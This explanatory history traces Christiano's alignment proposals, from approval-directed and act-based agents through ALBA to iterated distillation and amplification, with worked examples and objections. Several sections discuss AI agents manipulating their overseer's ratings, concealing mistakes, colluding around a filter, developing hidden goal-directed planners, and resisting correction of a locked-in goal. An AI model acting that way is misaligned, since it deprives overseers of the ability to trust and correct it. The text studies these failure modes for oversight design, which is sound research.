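# How the names changed from act-based agents to iterated distillation and amplification, 2014–2018

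## What the early amplification essays were about

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a proposal for training AI systems to do work that people cannot easily check. Paul Christiano, an American computer scientist, developed it with a few colleagues in a series of online essays between 2014 and 2018. Earlier names for the proposal and names for its parts include approval-directed agents, act-based agents, HCH, ALBA and capability amplification. These names mean different things, though they are easy to confuse when read out of order, and explaining how they differ covers much of the technical content.

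Christiano was a graduate student for most of this period. In *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, a page from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds research on AI risk, Kumar (2016) lists him as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, with a recommended grant of $50,000 for a project on "counterfactual human oversight". He finished his doctorate in learning theory (the mathematics of what algorithms can learn from data) in 2017 and then joined OpenAI. According to Daniel Filan, who later interviewed him for the podcast AXRP, Christiano eventually ran its language model alignment team.

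Most of the essays came out on Christiano's Medium blog, which he first called AI Control and later renamed. He announced the first essay in this line, *Approval-directed agents* of 1 December 2014, in a short forum post, where he explained that he had put the text on Medium as an experiment because the site let readers comment on single sentences. The early essays are working notes that argue from thought experiments and report no results, and they did not go through a journal. In the copy of *Approval directed agents* on Arbital, a now-defunct wiki for explanations, Christiano calls his own details "illustrative at best" and ends with a list of things that worried him.

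One section of that essay argues that a blind search over candidate programs, judged only by their outward behaviour, probably could not produce the kind of agent he wanted. He later added a note above the section saying he no longer agreed with it. The Arbital copy lacks the note, so its readers could think he still held that view.

Christiano treated the names as provisional, as he did the arguments. In *Act-based agents* (also copied on Arbital), he adopted the title's term "unless I hear something better" and credited it to "Eliezer", meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a persistent critic of Christiano's approach. Yudkowsky also suggested the acronym HCH.

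In the autumn of 2018, Christiano gathered old and new essays into a sequence on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. Christiano (2018), *Iterated Amplification*, put the oldest essays under "Basic intuition" and recent descriptions of the training procedure under "The scheme". The reposts carry the dates of reposting. On LessWrong, the Forum's sister site, *Approval-directed agents* is dated 22 November 2018 and *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, by Ajeya Cotra, is dated 30 November 2018, but the first essay is more than three years older than Cotra's summary, which gave the method its lasting name.

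### How a machine learns from people

Machine learning needs a training signal, such as examples, scores or corrections, that pushes a system towards some behaviours and away from others. The essays use two ways of supplying this signal. In *reinforcement learning*, the system tries something, receives a score called the *reward*, and shifts towards whatever scored well. A system can earn a high reward without serving the purpose behind it. For example, if a call centre pays its clerks for each call they close, some will hang up on callers to close more calls.

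In *imitation learning*, the learner copies a demonstration instead of learning from a score. A new barista might watch a colleague pull an espresso and repeat the movements, including any bad habits. Someone who learns from a score, such as a dart player, can surpass her coaches because she keeps getting feedback on her own throws. The barista has no such feedback and can't surpass the colleague by copying alone.

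In these essays, the *overseer* is the person or system that judges a learner's actions during training, much as a driving instructor grades a pupil's lane changes and parking. In Christiano's 2014 essay, the overseer is a human named Hugh, who may spend hours on a decision that the machine makes in an instant and may have assistants and powerful computers. In most cases Hugh never rates the action, because the agent only predicts what rating he would give. The overseer can also be another machine, and the later essays depend heavily on that possibility.

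A *goal-directed agent* chooses its actions for their effect on some long-term outcome. A satellite navigation system, for example, chooses each turn to reach the destination, so a turn that looks absurd to the driver may be right. If two towns share a name and you enter the wrong one, it will take you there by the best route. In 2014 Christiano observed that most people thinking about AI safety assumed machines would be goal-directed and asked how to make their goals agreeable to people. His essays begin by doubting that assumption and suggest that one could perhaps build a capable machine that chooses actions based on someone's judgement of the actions themselves.

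### When the judge falls behind

People who provide the training signal for a machine have to be able to recognize good work. Often this is easy. Someone who can add a column of figures can show a machine how to do it, and someone who can't write a tune can still say which of two tunes she prefers. But suppose a system that has absorbed everything ever published on hydrology drafts a fifty-year plan for a city's water supply. Nobody on the city council could have written the plan, or can tell from reading it whether a rival plan would serve the city better. The councillors will still rate it, but their rating will reflect how good the plan looks to them rather than how well it would serve the city.

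The training signal goes wrong just as the learner becomes powerful enough for the error to matter. A weak learner does little damage because it is poor at finding plans that look good but are bad. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores well, so a stronger learner will find more of these plans. In the extreme case, the system keeps up false appearances or has learned to manipulate the people who score it.

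The obvious remedies have drawbacks. One could score results instead of appearances, but the water plan takes fifty years to produce its result, and the city cannot reverse the plan. Christiano objected more generally that an overseer who judges outcomes directly must be able, at least in principle, to evaluate the entire future, which would require a far wiser judge than any available. Another remedy is to keep a person in charge of every decision. According to the project summary that Kumar reproduces, such control does make each decision reflect what the operator wants, but it becomes more limiting and more expensive as AI improves. An organisation that insists on it will move more slowly than one that doesn't.

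Training a system by imitation avoids the problem of flawed evaluations, but the system won't outperform people unless it has something better than an unaided person to copy.

In the interview with Filan, Christiano guessed that failing to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation. He described a world in which machines do nearly all the important thinking and each human has, in effect, ten bad employees. The figure is his own rough estimate, given some years after the essays, and nobody can check it. But it explains why he wanted a method that would keep working well past human ability, not just one that works today.

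The proposals under all these names share the hope that the judge can improve along with the learner. The process starts with a person and a machine weaker than the person. The person can judge the machine's work, so the training signal is good and training produces a trustworthy assistant. The person then gets that assistant, or many copies of it. Together they can judge work that the person could not judge alone, so they can train a slightly stronger machine, which becomes the assistant for the next round. The argument works like mathematical induction. The base case is a human judging a weak machine, and the inductive step is that if this round's judge is good enough, the next round's judge will be too.

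The method then depends on the amplification step, which has two requirements. First, a person with assistants must judge better than the person alone, by enough to stay ahead of the next learner. Some questions may not break into pieces that an assistant can handle, and extra help then adds little. Second, the assistants must be trustworthy. The person relies on an assistant while judging its successor, so a slight bad tendency in the assistant can pass into every later round, with nobody left who can see it. A method might meet either requirement and fail the other, and several of the names in this literature exist because Christiano wanted to work on the two separately.

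The idea is older than the word "amplification". In the 2014 essay, Christiano suggests that a trained agent could advise Hugh while he rates actions, help him define a better overseer, or oversee a more powerful successor itself. Over the next four years, he mostly added detail about the amplification step, along with many reasons why it might fail.

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) complained that the proposal had many free variables. Whenever he raised an objection, Christiano's answer met it locally but, in Yudkowsky's view, made some other difficulty worse. He could find no concrete setup in which every part worked at once, and he doubted that there was one. The complaint describes the essays fairly, since they offer a family of procedures and Christiano himself presented the approach as a research programme that he had not yet worked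 out. It doesn't necessarily refute the approach, because a programme can have open variables and still be sound. But some of the names fix several of those variables and others leave nearly all of them open, so a writer who swaps one name for another can change the proposal without noticing.

### Four questions the names answer

Issa Rice's public wiki on AI safety has a page called *Iterated amplification* that lists twenty-eight terms, among them "benign", "distillation", "ALBA", "approval-directed agent" and "overseer". The list does not help much by itself, because it gives no sign that the terms refer to different sorts of thing. A list of baking words such as "baguette", "crisp", "kneading" and "recipe" would confuse someone who had never seen bread in the same way.

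The names in Christiano's essays sort by the question each one answers.

The terms "approval-directed" and "act-based" describe agents by what guides their choices. Both contrast with "goal-directed".

"Benign", "corrigible" and "aligned" describe properties that a system can have or lack, however its makers built it. If the system is to be trusted, such a property must survive from one round of amplification to the next, whatever else happens.

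"Amplification" and "capability amplification" refer to making an agent stronger by moving from a person working alone to a person working with assistants.

"ALBA", "iterated distillation and amplification" and "iterated amplification" refer to the whole training procedure, a loop in which one stage makes an agent stronger and another trains a new learner.

Approval-direction, amplification and benignness are worth keeping apart because they can vary independently. One can build an approval-directed agent with an ordinary person as overseer and no amplification, though the agent will be no wiser than that person's ratings. Amplifying an untrustworthy agent can produce a stronger agent that is still untrustworthy. One could also run all of ALBA and get an agent that is not benign. Christiano hoped to show that this would not happen, which only makes sense as a hope if "ALBA" and "benign" mean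 different things.

HCH doesn't fit the scheme well. It stands for "humans consulting HCH", an imaginary arrangement of people who can all pass questions on to further copies of the arrangement. Nobody proposes to build it, and it is best read as the ideal limit of the operation. The word "aligned" poses a different problem because other researchers used it differently. Carroll (2018), in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, found no single accepted definition and took Christiano's as one of the simplest to have gained some traction. Rice's page defines iterated amplification as the agenda Christiano works on, which applies the name of a procedure to a whole body of research.

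The table gives the dates of the original posts, with "by" where the evidence gives only a latest possible date. The IDA date comes from a critique that Yudkowsky wrote up on 16 March 2018, which already uses Cotra's title. "Corrigibility" appears as a heading in *Abstract approval-direction*, which Christiano wrote about a year after the first essay. The last row lies outside the period. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) uses both labels in that row for versions of amplification that differ in how the new learner trains.

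| Name | First use | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval-directed agent | 1 December 2014 | What the agent aims at |
| Act-based agent | After December 2014 (the surviving copy has no date) | What the agent aims at |
| Corrigible, in Christiano's essays | About the end of 2015 | What property it should keep |
| HCH | 29 January 2016 | What operation makes it stronger, taken to its limit |
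| ALBA | 2016 | What the whole procedure is |
| Capability amplification | 2016 | What operation makes it stronger |
| Benign | 2016 | What property it should keep |
| Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) | By 16 March 2018 | What the whole procedure is |
| Aligned, in the sense later called intent alignment | By December 2018 | What property it should keep |
| Iterated amplification | By October 2018 | What the whole procedure is |
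| Imitative amplification, approval-based amplification | By May 2020 | What the whole procedure is, in two versions |

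## From approval-directed agents (2014) to act-based agents

### Arthur's rule

In the December 2014 essay, Christiano imagines a machine, Arthur, that estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. In symbols, Arthur picks the action a that maximizes E[r(a)], where r(a) is Hugh's considered rating of a and E is the average over everything Arthur is unsure about. Christiano calls this behaviour *approval-directed*.

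A chess program with the goal of winning plays the move most likely to win, even if no human can say why it works. Arthur instead plays the move that Hugh would rate highest. If Hugh would still think a queen sacrifice was a blunder after studying it for three hours, Arthur won't play it, even if Arthur has calculated that it wins. In the Arbital copy of the essay, Christiano says the decisions are only as good as the weaker of Arthur and Hugh allows.

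In reply to the worry that this would serve Hugh poorly, Christiano argued, among other things, that Hugh can rate smaller decisions than moves, such as which line of play to examine next. A program makes a huge number of these decisions every second. If Hugh could (hypothetically) think hard about each one, the program might play far better than he does. Christiano accepted that such a program could make decisions too subtle for Hugh to follow, and he saw this as an advantage.

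Arthur's choice also depends on the numbers Hugh assigns. Suppose Arthur must decide whether to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh can avoid this by rating outcomes by how good or bad they are, for example 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.995 for waiting. Driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur waits. Hugh can also reserve high ratings for crossings that Arthur had good reason to think safe. Either way, Hugh still has to reason about consequences when he decides how to rate.

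### What happens when the designers make a mistake

Christiano's case for approval direction depends largely on how approval-directed agents behave when something goes wrong. A goal-directed machine with a slightly wrong goal has no reason to correct it, because a corrected machine would do less to achieve the current goal. Christiano called this *lock-in*. A designer might also lock in a bad decision theory (the machine's rule for turning beliefs and goals into choices) or a bad prior (its beliefs before it sees any evidence).

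Approval direction commits the designer to much less. If Arthur's decision theory recommends something Hugh would find repugnant, Hugh's rating counts against doing it. Arthur can also change its own reasoning, or even its overseer, if Hugh would approve. Christiano concluded that researchers might not need a full theory of rational agency before building a safe machine. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was working on such a theory at the time, so he and the institute disagreed about what to research as well as how to design machines.

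He also expected small errors to do little damage. If Hugh is bored and rates everything superficially, for example, Arthur will be lazy, but people will notice and somebody will fix it. A goal-directed machine with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the problem. Christiano acknowledged an exception, which is that nobody will notice the mistake if Hugh approves of actions that conceal it.

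The overseer's job is also smaller, because an overseer of actions needs to know only what the AI knows. In *Abstract approval-direction*, on Arbital, Christiano imagines an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Someone who reflected for long enough could find out which, but to make the AI choose well, its overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given the evidence the AI has and the time it has to think.

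Manipulation is harder to rule out. Christiano claimed that Arthur would not try to manipulate Hugh's judgements, unlike AIXI, a mathematical idealization of an agent that maximizes its future reward. A reader of the forum post doubted this, and suggested that if an argument were so cunning that reading it would make Hugh give Arthur top marks for showing it to him, Arthur would show it.

Christiano answered with two imaginary actions. Taking action X raises all of Hugh's ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. If Hugh's ratings without manipulation are, for example, 0.6 for X and 0.7 for Y, a reward maximizer does X, because X inflates its own rating to 0.8 while Y would receive 0.7. Arthur instead compares how Hugh would rate both actions in the same state. The ratings for X and Y are 0.6 and 0.7 if Hugh is in his normal state, and 0.8 and 0.9 if he isn't, so Arthur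 does Y whatever it believes about Hugh's state. For this to work, Hugh must also rate actions that Arthur did not take.

This protection can fail if manipulation would reverse Hugh's preferences, so that a manipulated Hugh ranks X above Y. Arthur's choice then depends on how likely it thinks the manipulation is. If Arthur confidently expects X to manipulate Hugh, X looks better, and choosing X makes the expectation true. Christiano conceded this but thought that other precautions mattered more, such as making each action too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control.

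Training on scores from an actual person brings back more of the problem, because it gives the agent an incentive to distort the rater's judgement. Christiano noted that this incentive operates only when a person looks at a proposal, but that some safety researchers still considered it fatal to the approach.

### How one agent helps to oversee the next

Hugh's wisdom limits how useful Arthur can be, so Christiano needed wiser overseers. On 21 December 2014, three weeks after the first essay, he published a short one showing how to get them with almost no extra effort by using Arthur's help. The sequence *Iterated amplification* lists it as *Approval-directed bootstrapping*.

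It begins by defining Hugh's rating of an action as what Hugh would say if someone stopped and asked him instead of carrying out the action. Hugh can get help with his answer. If Arthur proposes a way to file Hugh's tax return, for example, Hugh can ask Arthur whether one of the deductions is legal before rating the proposal. Arthur's reply is itself an action, so Arthur should give the reply that Hugh would rate most highly, and Hugh could consult Arthur again when rating that reply. The definition therefore includes an infinite chain of possible consultations, even before Arthur has acted.

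In practice, the engineers would ask the real Hugh about a small share of Arthur's proposals and train a model on his answers. At first Arthur knows little, so Hugh rates the proposals with almost no help. As Arthur learns, Arthur's help and Hugh's ratings improve together. Christiano expected the technology, rather than the overseer, to limit how far this process could go.

This requires early overseers that approve of being replaced by more powerful ones and can tell a real improvement from a false one. The essay does not prove that they will meet these conditions.

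Christiano explained in his writing on capability amplification that he had earlier called the process "bootstrapping" but had dropped the word because people used it for too many other things.

### A version that a programmer could write

Up to this point Arthur had been a thought experiment. In Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, which has no date, Christiano described a procedure that he said a programmer could write as code at the time. It uses two learning algorithms, A and B, and a human operator. Whenever the system needs to act, it runs through these steps:

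1. A proposes an action. With probability 99 per cent, the system carries it out and moves on.
2. In the remaining 1 per cent of cases, B sees the proposal and either lets it pass or challenges it. If B lets it pass, the system carries it out and B scores 0.
3. If B challenges, the system calls the operator. She may start further agents of the same design to help her look for faults in the proposal. B checks every action that these helpers propose.
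4. The operator gives A a score of +1 or −1 for the proposal and gives B +1 or −1 for the challenge.
5. The system drops the proposal and asks A for a new one.

A gets a score only in the rare cases that reach the operator, but it learns to choose as if every case will. The operator can therefore oversee A without watching everything it does. If B challenges a tenth of the proposals it sees, the operator reviews one action in a thousand.

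That calculation changes if B also challenges a tenth of the actions taken by the operator's helpers. If the helpers take five actions per review, each review leads to half another review on average, so one initial review becomes two in total. If they take twenty, each review leads to two more on average, and the operator never finishes.

Christiano wanted the procedure to have a property he called *scalability*. A method of controlling AI is scalable if it predictably keeps doing what its users intended as the underlying learning algorithms improve, without an unacceptable increase in effort. When a method breaks down as the algorithms improve, Christiano called this a "failure of scalability".

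He also gave a standard for success. If ordinary methods can automate a task at some cost, an approval-directed agent should be able to do it for little more, in a way the operator is happy with. For example, if a machine could design a rocket to help it make paperclips, an approval-directed agent should be able to design the rocket too, without side effects the operator would object to.

The proposal rests on three hopes. *Explicability* means that a system can explain its choices nearly as well as it can make them. *Efficacy* means that an operator with enough approval-directed helpers can judge an explanation as well as if she were as clever as they are. *Soundness* means that A can't learn to win approval by undermining the evaluation, for instance with a proposal that harms the operator's judgement as soon as she reads it.

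Explicability already looked difficult. A learner can work out how to fly a drone by trying things and seeing whether it crashes, but it's much harder to train one to tell a person why a particular motor adjustment was right. Christiano had also withdrawn one idea because of problems with soundness. He had recommended that a slightly less intelligent program filter whatever A and B produced before the operator saw it, but A and B might find ways to communicate with the filter, so its limited intelligence would guarantee nothing. He called the withdrawal a possible "bad omen of surprises to come".

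He expected an agent built this way to perform worse than the best existing systems in most domains, and he thought a working version might have nothing in common with his description. He still valued being able to write the code at all, because researchers could then study some of the long-term worries as practical failures of a real system.

### Three learners under one name

An agent that seeks approval might learn to get it by manipulation. One alternative is to train the agent to copy people. Christiano raised that possibility in the discussion of soundness. Another alternative is to have the agent work out what the person wants and act on that.

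In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, published on Arbital, Christiano distinguishes two ways to learn what a person wants. An *ambitious* value learner learns her preferences over the very long term. It could go on pursuing her goals if she died tomorrow, and over months and years it might act very differently from her because it predicts that this would serve her real aims better. Building one would require settling questions on which people are unsure and inconsistent, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others. A *narrow* value learner learns, for example, that she is trying to arrange an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, and helps her do that. It may correct mistakes she would recognise as mistakes, but it won't replace her plans for the week with better ones of its own.

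Christiano thought that researchers interested in AI safety mostly had the ambitious version in mind and dismissed the narrow one too quickly. He argued that people's short-term aims include some very general ones, such as staying in control of the machines they use, gaining resources and understanding the world better. A machine could use all its ingenuity to pursue these aims and leave the results under human control.

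*Act-based agents* groups the approval-directed agent, the imitation learner and the narrow value learner under the name Yudkowsky suggested. It probably came after the essay on the concrete proposal, because Christiano refers in it to a fuller discussion under the heading "efficacy". In the Arbital text, an approval-directed agent takes the action its user would most approve of, an imitation learner takes the action the user would tell it to take, and a narrow value learner takes the action the user would prefer it to take. All three focus on the user's short-term preferences about what to do next.

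These definitions sound almost identical, but they can give different answers. Suppose Maya has to be in Lisbon for a meeting at noon on Thursday and asks a travel assistant to get her there. The assistant is considering three bookings, with invented scores:

| Booking | Maya's approval after reflection (0 to 1) | Probability that Maya would order it | Benefit to Maya on this trip (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
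| Her usual direct flight on Thursday morning | 0.6 | 0.70 | 55 |
| A flight on Wednesday evening, with a hotel | 0.9 | 0.25 | 70 |
| A train to a smaller airport and a short flight on Thursday | 0.4 | 0.05 | 85 |

An imitation learner books the direct flight, because that is what Maya would most likely ask for. An approval-directed agent books the Wednesday flight. Maya wouldn't usually think of it, but on reflection she would remember that fog often delays the morning flight. A narrow value learner books the train and the short flight. It has learned from millions of past journeys that this route is cheap, restful and almost never late, which is all Maya wants from the trip. Maya can't check the pattern, so the plan looks odd to her and she rates it low.

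If assistants Maya trusted could show her the delay records, her approval of the third booking might rise to 0.95, and the approval-directed agent would choose it too. An ambitious value learner might conclude that Maya would be happier in a different job and book nothing.

The same approach covers direct orders. On Arbital, Christiano gave the example of a user who says "paint all the cars pink". An act-based agent treats these words as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. The user would consider how well a step serves the painting, but she would also object to its side effects, so the agent should avoid painting a neighbour's car.

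The grouping was useful because the three learners share research problems, but it also hid differences between them. Christiano later told a forum reader that he saw only one reason to prefer approval direction to plain imitation, which was that copying someone's behaviour may be harder than doing the same task in a very different way. He also admitted to a reader that he had used "narrow" carelessly. In *Act-based agents* he had applied it to any short-term preference, but he normally kept it for a distinction within value learning.

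### The crater

Christiano thought that act-based agents could tolerate considerable error about what people want. Even the vaguest understanding of humans is enough to guess that the user doesn't approve of being killed, wouldn't order it and doesn't want it. He pictured the possible interpretations of human preferences as a landscape, with the right one in the middle of a wide crater of interpretations that are good enough. An agent that lands anywhere in the crater will, for example, ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating her, and her corrections will lead it towards the middle.

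For example, suppose that the estimates Maya's assistant makes of her approval are wrong by up to 0.2. It might then put the usual flight (0.8) above the Wednesday flight (0.7), and she would have a slightly worse trip. But an action such as cancelling her passport has a true score of about 0.01, so an error of 0.2 would still leave it far from the top.

The drawback of this tolerance is that act-based agents, in Christiano's words, "only have as much foresight as the user". For them to act wisely, the user has to be roughly their intellectual peer. He thought this requirement was less demanding than it sounds, because the user can take her time, use other act-based agents or hand the job to people she trusts. He meant the arrangement to last only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable, when he expected current thinking about AI to be obsolete.

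Christiano reported in a comment that Yudkowsky objected to this optimism. A machine that predicts people has to generalize from what it has seen. It might learn to predict that humans take and approve whatever actions maximize expected utility, with a notion of utility that fits all the ordinary cases but is subtly wrong. In an unusual situation, the action that maximizes this learned utility could kill the user, and the machine would predict that she approves.

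In a related exchange, Yudkowsky compared the problem to a row of ten barrels that a person can see into and a machine can't. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" for each. The tenth holds white balls, and the machine says "red". The mistake looks absurd to the person, but the guess was sensible given the machine's evidence.

Christiano replied that the fatal prediction would be objectively bad, and would look comically bad to a human. The question was how hard it would be for a machine to notice that the prediction was bad, or at least uncertain, and how much of the apparent obviousness comes from humans predicting other humans. He still thought it was easy to predict that people generally won't endorse actions that kill them.

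That is a reasonable answer about death, which is a very clear case, but it is weaker for harm that builds up slowly. Yudkowsky gave the example of an important remark that a user would make in about one of every hundred rounds of instructions. In any single round, the best guess is that she won't make it. If the rounds are independent, a real user has about a 63 per cent chance of making the remark at least once in a hundred rounds, but a machine that always acts on its best guess would never take it into account. The result could be a disaster even though each prediction looks reasonable.

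Ryan Carey raised a different objection in the comments. He accepted the crater for the kinds of actions people actually take, but not for a machine that searches for the highest score. Suppose the assistant considers a million possible actions and badly overestimates one in every 100,000, so that ten bad actions have inflated scores. A machine that picks at random from the range of things people do has one chance in 100,000 of choosing one of them, but a machine that looks for the highest score will very probably find one. The objection applies more strongly to the approval-directed agent and the narrow value learner than to an imitation learner that samples its actions from a model of human behaviour, even though the name "act-based" covers all three.

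### Is an act-based agent a separate kind of agent?

Christiano wrote that there "is clearly a difference" between act-based agents and traditional rational agents, but that it was "not entirely clear what the key difference is". In his chess example, a player might prefer castling because she doesn't want to lose her bishop, because she wants to win, because she wants people to respect her research team, or because she wants a fulfilling life. She might also have narrower preferences, about which steps of thought lead to the move. Somewhere along this scale, serving her preferences turns into pursuing a goal on her behalf, but Christiano could not say where, or at which points errors stay harmless.

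Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects the later doubts. One is that an agent that maximizes approval is still a maximizer, and may well look for ways to trick whoever gives the score. The 2014 essay contains an answer, which is to make the agent's internal decisions approval-directed too. Arthur should carry out a calculation because Hugh would approve of it, not because it will help find highly rated actions. Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for flaws in his own judgement, so this Arthur wouldn't conduct one.

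Approval can't direct every step inside the machine, because at the lowest level a computer just follows instructions, such as moving data between registers. Christiano pointed out that goal-directed machines have the same limit, and that designers of either kind choose the low-level rules for their overall effect. But he also wrote that probably the most important open question was whether a clever approval-directed agent could be built without goal-directed parts. Neither the essay nor its successors answer this question.

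Another answer in Rice's summary is that the agent searches over single actions instead of long plans. To brainwash Hugh, it would have to find a chain of steps, each of which Hugh would rate highly. How much this protects him depends on the size of an action. Hugh can see what he is approving if the action is sending one email. But if the action is adopting a fifty-year plan for the water supply, the agent is again searching for the long plan that looks best to him. Rice observes that Christiano sometimes counts things as large as "help me stay in control" as single actions. An agent that takes actions this large is hard to tell from one with a goal, so "act-based" seems to describe a difference of degree more than a separate kind of machine.

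Rice also records a worry that the learned model might best predict what Hugh will approve of by developing an internal planner with goals of its own. The outer approval-directed layer might then lose control of that planner. One reply that Rice attributes to Christiano is that the overseer should be much smarter than the agent in training, and so able to catch such problems. This would require a reliable way to make overseers smarter, which the bootstrapping essay had only sketched.

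## ALBA and capability amplification, 2016–2017

On 23 February 2016 Christiano published ALBA, short for "algorithm learning by bootstrapped approval-maximization", a scheme that set out each stage of the loop. In his 2014 essay on bootstrapping, Arthur, the machine being trained, helped Hugh rate Arthur's own proposals. ALBA instead uses a series of machines, each of which helps train the next.

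### The sequence of agents

ALBA alternates between fast agents and slow ones. The fast agents (A1, A2 and so on) are trained machines that answer almost at once. Each slow agent (B1, B2 and so on) is a person working with many copies of a fast agent, and may take hours to answer. B0 is the person working alone.

To take an invented example, suppose Hugh wants a machine that can audit a company with 50 branches, each of which has 50 invoices to check. ALBA would go roughly like this:

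1. Hugh, as B0, trains A1 on single invoices. A1 gives a verdict on each invoice, Hugh scores a sample of the verdicts, and A1 learns to give whatever verdict would score highest.
2. Hugh then works with copies of A1, and together they are B1. To judge a branch, Hugh asks A1 about its 50 invoices and thinks over the replies.
3. B1 trains A2 on whole branches. A2 gives its verdict on a branch in a second, and B1 takes hours to score each verdict in a small sample.
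4. Hugh and copies of A2 are B2. Hugh asks A2 about each of the 50 branches and judges the company. B2 can now train A3 to judge a company in a second, and so on.

Hugh never has to read all 2,500 invoices. He could skip the later training and build the whole audit out of copies of A1, but the work would multiply by 50 at each level, so auditing a group of 50 such companies would take 125,000 answers. Once trained, A2 can do in one quick answer what took B1 hours, so B2 needs about as long as B1 did.

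Each fast agent has a limit on its capacity, roughly how capable it can become, and the limit rises each round. This keeps the agent less capable than the overseer that scores it, so it is less likely to get high scores by exploiting the overseer's mistakes.

In the 2016 post, the slow agent's score is the only training signal, so A2 has no example audits to copy. A2 tries out verdicts, B1 scores some of them, and A2 learns to give the verdicts that B1 would approve of after hours of thought. Each fast agent is therefore an approval-directed agent in the sense of the 2014 essay, and each has a stronger overseer than the one before.

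The slow agents take a lot of computation to run, so the scheme is practical only if they give few scores. In March 2017, Christiano estimated how much extra computation he would be happy with. If a slow agent takes 1,000 times as much computation as the fast agent, and training needs one score for every 10,000 actions by the fast agent, scoring adds 10 per cent to the computation used in training. He allowed another 10 per cent for slower training, for a total of 20 per cent. The learner also has to do well on the actions that nobody scores, a problem that Christiano called *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*.

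Training many agents instead of one could take far longer. Christiano argued that the early agents are weaker and may need less training. If each takes a fifth as long to train as its successor, all the earlier agents together add at most 25 per cent to the training time of the last one.

### The two lemmas

Christiano's argument that the last agent in the sequence will be as trustworthy as Hugh is an induction that rests on two lemmas. He stated them for agents "aligned at capacity c", a definition that other researchers soon criticized. In plainer words:

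- The *bootstrapping lemma* is that if a fast agent is aligned at its level of capacity, the slow agent made of Hugh and its copies is aligned at a higher level.
- The *oversight lemma* is that if a slow agent is aligned at some level, a fast agent that learns from its scores, and stays within that level, is aligned too.

Hugh counts as aligned with himself. The oversight lemma then implies that A1 is aligned, the bootstrapping lemma implies the same for B1, the oversight lemma for A2, and so on.

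When Christiano restated the two unproven claims in March 2017, he wrote that nobody had formalized them yet and that it might not be possible to do so completely. The oversight lemma requires an overseer that can find out enough about why a learner gave an answer to score it properly. It also requires the learner to stay well behaved on questions unlike those in its training. If every branch in A2's training kept its books in pounds and the next one uses yen, Christiano would accept a muddled audit, but A2 must not start working against Hugh. The bootstrapping lemma requires Hugh and his assistants to make better decisions together than an assistant would alone, without the group acquiring aims that Hugh doesn't have.

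In October 2016 Christiano thought that amplification, the step behind the bootstrapping lemma, was less tractable than the other research problems he had outlined. He advised machine learning researchers against working on it and recommended it to people with a philosophical bent. In March 2017 he wrote that the largest technical uncertainty was whether learners could be robust enough to avoid malign behaviour, which is a doubt about the oversight lemma. He still guessed that the basic strategy, which nobody had tried, had a chance "perhaps as high as 50%" of eventually working for the kind of learning it was meant for.

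In 2017, Christiano and another researcher argued about how far Hugh can rely on a trained assistant whose workings he can't follow. The exchange took place in the comments on *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, an assessment of ALBA. Christiano imagined watching an engineer who is less capable than him in every respect build a toaster, then checking that it makes toast. He thought it seemed reasonable to use the toaster, even without a theory of how the engineer thinks.

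The other researcher accepted the toaster, since it's easy to show that toast doesn't interfere with anyone's reasoning, but worried about objects that are hard to reason about, such as a typical microprocessor, which may have flaws or back doors that nobody can easily detect. A trained network seems more like the microprocessor, because Hugh can't tell what it has learned by watching its training. Christiano's engineer is also weaker than the person watching him. The scheme has to create this condition, which is why the capacity limits matter so much to the oversight lemma.

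### What the letters stand for

Christiano already called the two steps "amplification" and "distillation" in the February 2016 post. Amplification turns a fast agent into a slower and stronger one, as when Hugh starts working with copies of A1. Distillation trains a new fast agent on the slow one's judgement, as when B1 trains A2. Machine learning researchers already used "distillation" for training a small network to imitate a large one.

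His section headings pair distillation with approval-maximization and amplification with algorithm learning. The acronym therefore spells out the same loop that Ajeya Cotra's title named two years later:

| Part of "ALBA" | What happens | Matching part of "IDA" |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm learning | Many small steps by a fast agent add up to a better decision | Amplification |
| Bootstrapped | Each agent helps to train a stronger one | Iterated |
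| Approval-maximization | A fast agent learns to get high scores from a slow one | Distillation |

"Algorithm learning" is the least obvious of the three. Researchers were trying to train systems to learn step-by-step procedures, such as how to sort a list, from examples. Christiano was interested in *approval-directed algorithm learning*, in which an overseer's approval guides each step of the computation as well as the final answer. In the audit, the steps are questions such as "does this invoice match a payment?", and the learner would choose each question because Hugh would approve of asking it. This applies Christiano's earlier idea that Arthur's internal decisions should be approval-directed too.

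"Distillation" is a broader term than "approval-maximization", which specifies that the training signal is a score the learner tries to maximize. "Distillation" also covers a learner that copies the slow agent, and this difference matters for the reliability of the whole scheme.

### How small errors grow

The lemmas treat an agent as either aligned or not aligned. A real A1 would be right nearly all the time. Suppose that it errs on 0.1 per cent of invoices and that B1 asks it about 50. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

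1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 0.049,

or about 4.9 per cent. If A2 then inherits that error rate and B2 asks it about 50 branches, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.951^50 ≈ 0.92.

If an assistant is wrong once in a thousand times, then after two rounds the audit contains a mistake about nine times in ten, and by the third round a mistake is practically certain.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that Hugh catches none of them, and that A2 errs exactly as often as B1 meets an error. If Hugh catches nine errors in ten, B1 meets an uncaught error about 0.5 per cent of the time, B2 about 2.5 per cent and B3 about 12 per cent, so the rate still grows about fivefold each round. If every copy of A1 makes its mistakes at the same moments, the 4.9 per cent falls to 0.1 per cent, but the copies can't correct one another.

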